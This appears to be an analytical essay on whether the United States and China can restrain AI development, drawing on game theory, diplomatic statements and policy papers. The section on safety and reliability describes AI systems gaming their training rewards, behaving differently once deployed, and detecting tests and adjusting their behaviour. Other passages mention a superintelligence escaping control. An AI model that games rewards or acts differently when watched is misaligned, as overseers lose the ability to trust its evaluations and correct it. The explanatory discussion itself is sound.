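# Great-power self-restraint in AI development, and whether it can make AI safe and reliable

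## What self-restraint by a great power means

After US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

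Taken at face value, the agreement is a case of self-restraint, meaning that a state chooses not to develop, deploy or use something it could, though it has no legal duty to refrain. This matters in AI because two rivals, the United States and China, lead in frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Some researchers expect such systems to lead to superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who favour restraint argue that a race to superintelligence would leave too little time to make the technology safe. Their critics reply that a country that slows down alone will lose, while others don't trust promises at all and want legal limits.

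### How restraint differs from law and from force

A treaty or domestic law also restrains a state, but it adds a legal duty and consequences for breaching it. A leader can accept restraint but refuse the duty. Trump rejected global regulation of AI in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Law does not necessarily last longer than self-restraint. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes that treaty's collapse along with several others. But a treaty does give the other party a text to cite when it complains of a breach.

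Some cases fall between self-restraint and law. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memo forbidding the use of AI to get around existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. American officials had to obey the memo, but a later president could withdraw it, and no other country could hold the United States to it. From China's perspective, the memo was therefore closer to self-restraint than to law.

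A pause is restraint that ends on a set date or when set conditions are met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In October 2025 it asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites both appeals as signs of growing concern, but they would require very different sacrifices. A state can make up six months of lost development, while a halt that lasts until scientists agree could continue for decades.

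Restraint also differs from giving way to a threat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who urged governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A country that stopped building because it feared such a strike would not be restraining itself in any useful sense. A country that lacks the means to build is not restraining itself either. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. If a shortage of better chips slows Chinese laboratories, we cannot infer from the slowdown what China would choose.

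A state may have several motives for restraint at once. Its restraint may be unilateral, meaning it holds back whatever its rivals do, or reciprocal, meaning it holds back only as long as they do the same. Reciprocal restraint carries a mild threat, since each side will resume building if the other does, but resuming is not an attack. A state can also go first in the hope that others will follow. McNamara describes a Cold War idea for this, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), in which one power takes a voluntary step and then keeps trying to persuade the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to try it in AI, partly because military advantage matters less to its AI policy.

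### Four things a state can hold back

The most obvious thing for a great power to restrain is the pace of AI development. A government might pause work on the most capable systems so that safety research can catch up, a choice that Roussel and colleagues analyse. Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to agree to one could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

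A state can instead give up particular capabilities while letting general progress continue. It might, for example, decline to build a system that can design new biological weapons. Katzke and Futerman would deal with such systems, along with autonomous military drones and automated cyberwarfare, under separate agreements. They think a treaty covering all AI development would be infeasible because civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI look too much alike.

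Restraint in deployment and military use limits how AI is used without removing the technology. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to give up any models or chips.

The last thing a great power can restrain is its use of superiority against rivals. A country with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all the others and keep doing so, could still choose to leave their nuclear deterrents intact and their governments alone. Some American writing favors less restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United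 States to get far enough ahead to oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that this plan assumes Washington could either intimidate Beijing or disarm it at an acceptable cost. It also warns of preventive war, an attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rivals that expect a country to use its lead to the full have a reason to attack before it gains that lead.

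A great power can restrain itself in one area of AI while competing openly in another. Bessent presented the Shenzhen agreement as unrelated to competition, but said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. The interview came days after the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Saying that a country "shows restraint in AI" therefore means little without specifying what it is holding back.

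### Why restraint is hard to keep up

Much of the argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When the dilemma is applied to AI, cooperating means pausing development and defecting means racing. If China pauses, the United States can win by racing, and if China races, the United States must race too or lose. The same reasoning applies to China. More trust would not help in this game, because a player who was sure the other would pause would still do better by racing.

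Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation easier, because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Washington and Beijing deal with each other repeatedly, over trade and much else. But a race that ended in a decisive lead would have a last round, and nobody could punish the winner afterwards.

The stag hunt starts from different preferences. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters who have lost sight of each other can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan. Either could catch a hare alone, but each would rather have a share of the stag, so neither gains by abandoning a partner who keeps to the plan. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both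 hunt the stag and one in which both settle for hares. To reach the better one, the hunters need confidence in each other.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from an assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would let its first owner dominate every other military. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, a system that escaped control could overpower the state that made it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other side to.

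I think the argument holds only if leaders weigh these dangers as Katzke and Futerman do.

They concede that a government may rationally build superintelligence, despite some risk to all humanity, if it believes a rival is likely enough to build it otherwise. Roussel and colleagues' mathematical model can produce either game, depending largely on how bad a loss of control seems compared with the prize for winning. The disagreement is therefore more about what leaders fear most than about game theory.

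Both games also assume that each side knows what the other wants, but states often do not. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this problem famous in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes for its own safety make its rivals feel less safe. They respond in kind, the first state takes the response as proof of hostility, and the two can end up in competition or even at war although their goals were compatible. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, puts this result at the centre of his argument.

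AI seems especially prone to such spirals. Rendall and colleagues point out that it is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same data centres and disagree about who is ahead. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) advises states not to describe their systems as giving them an unprecedented decisive advantage, and not to declare that an "AI arms race" is under way, because either statement puts pressure on rivals to move faster. Fear of falling behind also makes unilateral restraint unattractive. A US commission on AI and national security argued that the country should not give up lethal autonomous weapons while its enemies kept theirs, a position that *Global, selective, or both?* (2026) treats as a classic security dilemma.

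Jervis also argued that states are more likely to cooperate when each would lose little if the other cheated and gain little by cheating itself, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual conflict does great harm, and when each expects the other to cooperate. With superintelligence, the great harm from mutual conflict favors cooperation. But the harm to a state whose partner cheats would also be great, which makes cooperation less likely, at least for anyone who believes that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy.

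A commitment is credible if others believe it because the promiser will have reason to keep it when the time comes. Katzke and Futerman note that a public statement is a weak commitment, since a government that breaks it risks only its reputation. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to survival, and they put more hope in verification, which means checking that another party is keeping to a limit. Verification does not reduce the temptation to break the limit, but it lets each side see a breach in time to respond. A promise not to exploit superiority is especially hard to rely on, because rivals need to believe it before the lead exists, and the leader has to keep it afterwards, when rivals can no longer do much about a breach.

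### Whose restraint it is

Here, a great power in AI is a state that can build frontier systems, or could soon, largely with resources it controls. McNamara names the United States and China as the front-runners, with the European Union behind but still competitive and Russia further back. Roussel and colleagues model only two players, arguing that very few places have the computing power and talent. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called the United States and China the biggest AI powers and said they had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

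*AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024) criticises this narrow focus on a few states, observing that talk of an arms race itself favours powerful states as the actors who count. Other countries matter too. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Restraint by two governments might therefore only buy time.

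Self-restraint is harder to define when private companies develop the technology. McNamara writes that governments develop nuclear weapons and keep them under lock and key, whereas private industry drives AI and the US military now depends on civilian innovation. A president can order the armed forces not to let AI launch a missile, but cannot slow the development of frontier AI simply by deciding to, because companies do that work. The government has to regulate them, persuade them or withhold what they need, so showing restraint towards a foreign rival means compelling companies at home. If the companies slow down on their own, the state has not restrained itself, though its rivals may welcome the slowdown just as much.

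Governments also have a motive to leave the companies alone. *Global, selective, or both?* describes a regulatory race to the bottom, in which countries neglect safety in the hope that local firms will thrive. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats.

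### Safe and reliable

An AI system is safe if it does no serious harm and stays under human control. It is reliable if it consistently does what its makers or users intend. A system can have one property without the other. For example, a translation program that mistranslates one menu in ten is safe but unreliable. A cyberweapon that shuts down hospitals exactly as ordered is reliable, but it does serious harm.

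Both are affected by what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals that people mean to give it. Rendall and colleagues explain how it arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the behaviour its trainers want. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Training also rewards a system's behaviour while leaving the reasons for it largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. A system may therefore perform well throughout training and act differently once in use. Frontier systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so a good test result is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. In a powerful system with access to weapons or infrastructure, such unreliability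 is itself dangerous.

Different kinds of restraint affect safety and reliability differently. A human who must approve a strike may catch an AI system's mistake, which makes the system safer to use but no more reliable. The human may also come to trust the system too much, a risk that Rendall and colleagues see especially in crises. A slower pace gives researchers time to work on reliability, but they have to use it well. Even if a system works perfectly, a government can use it to coerce its neighbours. Engineers can't prevent that, so it depends on the government's restraint in using its superiority.

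Positions on great-power restraint differ on three questions. The first is whether racing is worthwhile, given what the winner might gain and what everyone might lose. The second is whether a rival can believe a promise to hold back and check that the other side is keeping it. The third is whether AI would be any safer if the promise held. Someone who thinks racing is worthwhile will want to keep the lead regardless of the other two answers. Someone who thinks it isn't may still refuse to slow down without a credible promise from the rival. Even if two governments kept their promises, they could find that the systems they already have are neither safe nor reliable.

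## The case for restraint by the major powers

Since 2021, Chinese diplomats have asked the major powers to hold back in military AI. Several American analysts have also argued that restraint would serve the United States. Some want the country to keep building quickly and promise only not to attack a rival's programme, while others want it to stop short of superintelligence.

### What China asks for

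In December 2021 China presented its position on military AI at a UN conference in Geneva reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), urged countries, "especially major countries", to use the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner" and to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". It feared that pursuing such an advantage would lead to miscalculation, weaken trust and upset the strategic balance. Li Song, the ambassador who presented the paper, said more bluntly that great powers above all "should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

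The ministry accepted that states could keep developing advanced weapons and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities", provided that humans could suspend the weapons at any time. It asked countries to "enhance self-restraint" in AI research and development, but the rest of that sentence is about weapons. It did not propose slowing civilian AI, and it ended by defending every country's right to technological progress.

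Chinese officials have repeated this position with small additions. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 again asked major countries for prudence in military AI, according to a later submission to the UN (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025)). The submission also asked states not to use AI to undermine others' legitimate security interests and proposed testing military systems according to their risk. In September 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should avoid an arms race and that humans must always keep the final decision (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had both the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat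 calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

The official texts offer little argument that restraint is in rivals' interest. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded a security research centre at Tsinghua University, offers more. Much of her essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, discusses *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. She writes that during the Cold War each superpower built up its arsenal in the name of preventing war and so made war more likely. They agreed on arms control and inspection only after years of debate and negotiation. AI is harder to inspect, because people can write and run programs on any networked computer without leaving the physical traces that a weapons factory does.

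Fu Ying concludes that neither country can monopolise technological progress and that both will suffer if cooperation fails. She gives a modest practical example: since 2019, scholars from her centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have worked on shared norms for AI weapons, including a ban on using them against nuclear power plants and large dams. She does not call for a halt to AI development. When she warns major powers against narrow self-interest, her only examples are American.

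### American versions of the argument

In American foreign policy, "restraint" is an older term for a grand strategy, a theory of how a country can best make itself secure. Its supporters believe that the nuclear deterrent already keeps the United States safe, so the country should fight fewer wars and make fewer military commitments abroad. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply this to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In their view, a rival's progress matters only if the gap grows large enough to threaten the American homeland. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, and they expect several centres of AI power to coexist.

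But Lonergan and Jensen want to restrain the rivalry with China without slowing AI. They favor fewer overseas operations and less use of trade restrictions to hold China back. They point out that China processes 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals and has already shown, in a trade dispute, that it can retaliate. They also want heavy investment in data, computing power and energy, and lighter regulation so that American companies can grow, and they would let the armed forces replace some personnel with drones. Their strategy might make AI somewhat safer by easing the fear of China that pushes companies to hurry, but it might also make AI less safe because companies would face fewer rules.

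*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, deals more directly with superintelligence. It responds to a proposal that great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Mazarr thinks such threats would make both sides nearly paranoid about each other and ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He proposes instead that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States show by its conduct that it does not intend to use new capabilities to subjugate anyone.

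Mazarr thinks there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so he also proposes better intelligence on Chinese progress and continued investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. His main proposal is resilience, which includes dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to function through disruption. He compares this to the Cold War, when each side could retaliate after any attack and so had less reason to fear one. Under this limited kind of restraint, both countries keep advancing but neither has much to gain by striking first.

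*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, goes furthest. It grants, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that make a race look necessary: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. For the advantage to be decisive, the system's abilities would have to grow too quickly for anyone to catch up, and the system would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman then ask what else would be true if both assumptions held.

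A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hoped would not escalate. On this argument, the United States could avoid an attack in three ways, none of which helps the case for racing. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, but a project of that size is very hard to hide. Or China might believe it could still win, but then the race would be close and leave no spare time for safety. Spying makes things worse, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the system, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal it.

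The same assumptions make losing control of the system more likely, because the sudden growth that made it decisive would leave researchers little time to develop ways to control it. Katzke and Futerman think that even if the system obeyed perfectly, the power it gave the few people in charge would probably undermine the democracy an American project was supposed to protect.

They illustrate the resulting choice with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. To see how much trust this requires, let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back:

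- Holding back is worth 10*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. A state could be fairly pessimistic about its rival and still do better by holding back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement need not be perfect. But the result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If holding back together were worth only 3 each, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however confident the state was.

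They argue against a race to superintelligence but not against competition in AI generally, and they say a country can pursue a broad technological lead without entering that race.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case in order, and they don't agree on every part of it. Put together, though, their arguments come to something like this:

1. The harm from a race would be shared, so the winner would suffer too.
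2. The leading powers cause most of the risk, because they build the most capable systems.
3. Other countries follow the leaders, both into a race and out of one.
4. No leader can expect a lasting monopoly, so there is less to win than there appears to be.

If all this is true, the leading powers would give up little by holding back, and they would reduce a danger to themselves.

Shared harm is most plausible if a superintelligence escapes human control, since nothing would confine the damage to the country that built it. A nuclear war over AI would also hurt both sides, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is likely. They find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they suspect that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would be much greater if a rival's systems were visibly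 improving at an explosive rate. Harm is less evenly shared with ordinary military AI, which is what China's diplomats mostly discuss. When a targeting system makes a mistake, the victims are usually the people where the weapon lands, who may be thousands of miles from the government that built the system.

A government might not stop developing AI unilaterally, even if everyone would share the harm. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build it. The shared harm is therefore a much stronger argument for restraint by both countries than for restraint by one.

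There is good evidence that a few actors build the most capable systems. Lonergan and Jensen report in the CSIS essay that in 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion, sums larger than most countries' national security budgets. But the biggest developers are not necessarily the most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. If one careless project could cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on the least cautious developer with the means to cause one.

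Misuse is even less concentrated. Mazarr expects individuals and groups to commit most deliberate misuse of AI, for example by making a pathogen or attacking infrastructure. Restraint by Washington and Beijing could delay the next generation of systems that such people might use, but it would not affect models that anyone can already download. One of those is Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes it as the world's largest open-source model by parameter count.

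History has clearer examples of states following each other into competition than into restraint. China's 2025 white paper on arms control states that nuclear threats during the Cold War compelled China to build its own bomb, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025). Rendall and colleagues think something similar could happen with AI. They believe that China is not yet obviously racing towards superintelligence, and that those who say it is are almost all Americans. But if American leaders keep saying so, China may feel it has no choice but to race.

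Rendall and colleagues also give an example of a rival following a move toward safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did not want its enemy to lose control of a warhead. They expect solutions to the alignment problem to spread in the same way, because no country wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence. That seems plausible, but a lock on a warhead does not make it less powerful, whereas a country that pauses AI development gives up a real advantage. The example is therefore better evidence that states will copy safety methods than that they will copy a pause.

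The claim that nobody could keep a monopoly depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across different fields. An AI system might propose a new drug or material in an afternoon, but people would still need years to test and manufacture it, and rivals could use that time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think spies would soon wipe out any lead, and another, James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Rivals would also try to prevent a monopoly. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, as saying that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

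Mazarr admits that a single, dramatic breakthrough would change his analysis, and that leaders might act rashly if they merely believed one was coming. Katzke and Futerman's argument starts from that kind of breakthrough. The two arguments contradict each other about the future, but together they make racing hard to defend, because there is no final victory to race for if a decisive lead is impossible, and trying to get one could start a war or end in a loss of control if it is possible.

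An AI lead could be big enough to bring wealth and military strength for a decade but too small to frighten a rival into attacking. Neither argument gives a country with such a lead much reason to slow down, and many American strategists probably have something like this lead in mind.

The premises also conflict. The faster AI spreads, the less likely a lasting monopoly becomes, but the less of the risk two powers can control through restraint. Neither government can take back a model's parameters once they are public. This conflict appears in China's position. Chinese officials want the major powers to be careful, but Fu Cong also told the Security Council that countries should encourage open-source AI, and Fu Ying credits open-source models with helping to prevent monopolies.

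### Whether China's interest discredits the argument

The obvious objection to China's position is that a country in second place gains when the leader stops, and the position's wording does suit such a country. A state that is well behind can modernise its forces as fast as it likes without coming near "absolute military advantage", so a rule against seeking one mostly constrains the United States. Chinese officials leave little doubt that they mean the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee in October 2026 that the United States was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages". He was talking mainly about nuclear forces and missile defence.

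China sets itself looser limits. Its 2025 white paper does not commit it to limits on any specific weapons system, according to Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025). According to the UTS analysis, the paper clearly reflects a Chinese tradition of arms control that the scholar Wu describes as putting military modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassuring rivals. In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology, according to Сизов's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026). None of this strictly breaks China's own rule, which has always allowed legitimate defence, but it shows that the rule forbids little.

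In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said that voluntary rules had proved unable to keep weapons out of space, and asked for negotiations on a treaty (Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026)). Such rules seem unlikely to work better for military AI, which is much easier to hide than a satellite. However, China's 2021 position paper looked forward to a universal international regime, so Chinese officials may regard restraint as a first step towards law.

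The charge of self-interest became sharper in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, in the English version from Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

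Guo's reply looks less strange given the question he was asked. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), a reporter had asked about both the slowdown and the claim that China's strength in AI could threaten American national security. Guo's Chinese phrase was closer to "spreading threat narratives", so he may have been objecting more to the second part of the question than to the first. The next day he was milder, saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, but that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). He did not endorse a slowdown in either reply.

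Apart from rivalry with the United States, Chinese officials give two main reasons for their position: every country has a right to develop, and the UN should be the main channel for governing AI so that developing countries have a say. On the first, Ambassador Shen Jian insisted at the UN in October 2025 that efforts to stop dangerous technology from spreading must not take away the right to use science peacefully, and he called for an end to "undue export control measures" (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, 2025). Fu Cong told the Security Council that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Most governments would have no say in a slowdown arranged by a few American companies, and Beijing could also see it as an attempt to keep the United States ahead.

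These reasons are consistent with what China has said since 2021, but they also limit how much restraint it can support. A right to develop AI without barriers is a reason to build more of it, and a rule that needs broad agreement at the UN could take years to negotiate.

However, the four premises can be true even if the people who state them benefit from the argument. American companies that warn against slowing down also have an interest in the outcome. Katzke and Futerman base their case for restraint only on what the United States should want. Roussel and colleagues likewise argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

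A government is more likely to keep a promise that benefits it. But China's interest in restraint depends partly on its being behind in AI. If its laboratories took the lead, a rule against seeking absolute advantage would start to constrain China, and its leaders might find the rule less attractive. American officials could learn something about this now by proposing a limit that would require both countries to give something up and seeing whether China accepted it.

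## The case for keeping the lead and deterring rivals

Some strategists would rather not depend on a rival's restraint at all. One group wants its own country to stay ahead, so that a rival's broken promise would do less damage. Another wants every country to expect sabotage if it tries to use AI to dominate the rest.

### Why a lead might make AI safer

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out the Trump administration's case for staying ahead in AI. It compares the race for "global dominance" to the space race. The administration expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages.

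One reason to want such a lead is protection against coercion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, oppose using AI to dominate the world, but they explain why a country might fear a rival's superiority. A state whose cyberweapons could suddenly wreck another country's infrastructure could coerce that country even if its nuclear forces were intact. A state that could also find every submarine and mobile missile launcher would have its rivals at its mercy, which they call a strategic monopoly.

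James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AI will ever cancel out a well-run nuclear arsenal. An attacker would have to destroy the whole arsenal at once, with a plan that nobody could test in advance, while the defender used decoys, moved its weapons at random and kept its systems off the internet. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI may lose markets, influence and conventional battles, but a rival still couldn't safely invade it. Countries would still have good reasons to want a lead, but the claim that they need one to survive would be weaker.

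A leader may also be able to set standards. *America's AI Action Plan* calls for other countries to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards. If they did, American companies and officials would strongly influence how developers everywhere test and secure their systems, without having to negotiate a treaty. But wide adoption makes AI safer only if the standards are strict. The plan includes some safety work, such as having the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and prepare for AI incidents.

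The argument that bears most directly on safety is that a lead gives developers time to test. If American laboratories were a year ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still release it six months before China had anything similar. With a lead of one month, they would have to choose between testing properly and staying ahead. This is why some people who worry a great deal about AI still want their own country to build it first.

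But a leader can only use its lead in this way by letting it shrink.

### Trump on risk and the race

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said that winning would help address the risks.

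A day later Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports six such posts. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", but that the Justice Department would watch it closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He said at a gathering of AI executives a week later that he preferred the industry to regulate itself (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026).

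By November Trump had softened, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave American AI in "a deep second position". He claimed that China had no such rules (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). But China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, although those rules are largely about political content.

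On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. News reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". If he opposes only globalist rules, he could still accept strict American ones.

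Trump's position in September was not really an argument for safety through leadership, because if the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to give up any of the lead to reduce it. He came closer to that argument in November, when he admitted there was something to manage. But if guardrails are acceptable only when they don't weaken the country's position in the race, the country will leave out any that would slow it down. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position in September. He wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China would itself be a national security threat.

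### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that commercial developers are already doing so. Cutting corners also becomes more harmful as AI systems improve. Today it might lead to a flawed product, but in a few years it might allow a catastrophic security failure.

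A national lead may not give the companies that hold it any extra time for testing. An American company that is a year ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and it worries about the smaller gap when it decides how long to test. The government could fix this by making all the American companies wait, or by letting them agree to wait. Amodei wanted roughly this, and Trump responded by accusing him of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

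Hendrycks and colleagues share Katzke and Futerman's worry that a government may risk losing control of AI if it thinks the alternative is defeat. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that a risk above three in a million would be too high, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Germany had already surrendered by then. In a close race with China, Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a chance of more than one in ten of losing control of AI. Someone who favours keeping the lead could fairly reply that this is why the lead should be large, but a large lead only helps if leaders notice that they are safely ahead and act accordingly. Trump believed in September that the United States was ahead, and still gave the race as his reason for not slowing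 down.

Another defence of speed doesn't depend on anyone slowing down later. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. But this argument depends on transparency as much as speed, and countries that are racing have good reasons to hide their progress. A faster race would also do nothing to make the systems more reliable.

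### The same argument from Beijing

Chinese officials rarely say in public that China must lead in AI to make it safe. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came closest to arguing for racing when he wrote in September 2026 that AI was "the main battleground for global technological competition". According to RTL Today, he warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order and singled out the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chen's fear of coercion resembles the American one, but he mainly warned about other countries' AI.

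Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition. Chinese experts do not expect China to suddenly find itself at a severe disadvantage. They care as much about using AI across the economy as about having the best model, and they think open-source models could give China global influence even if those models are less powerful.

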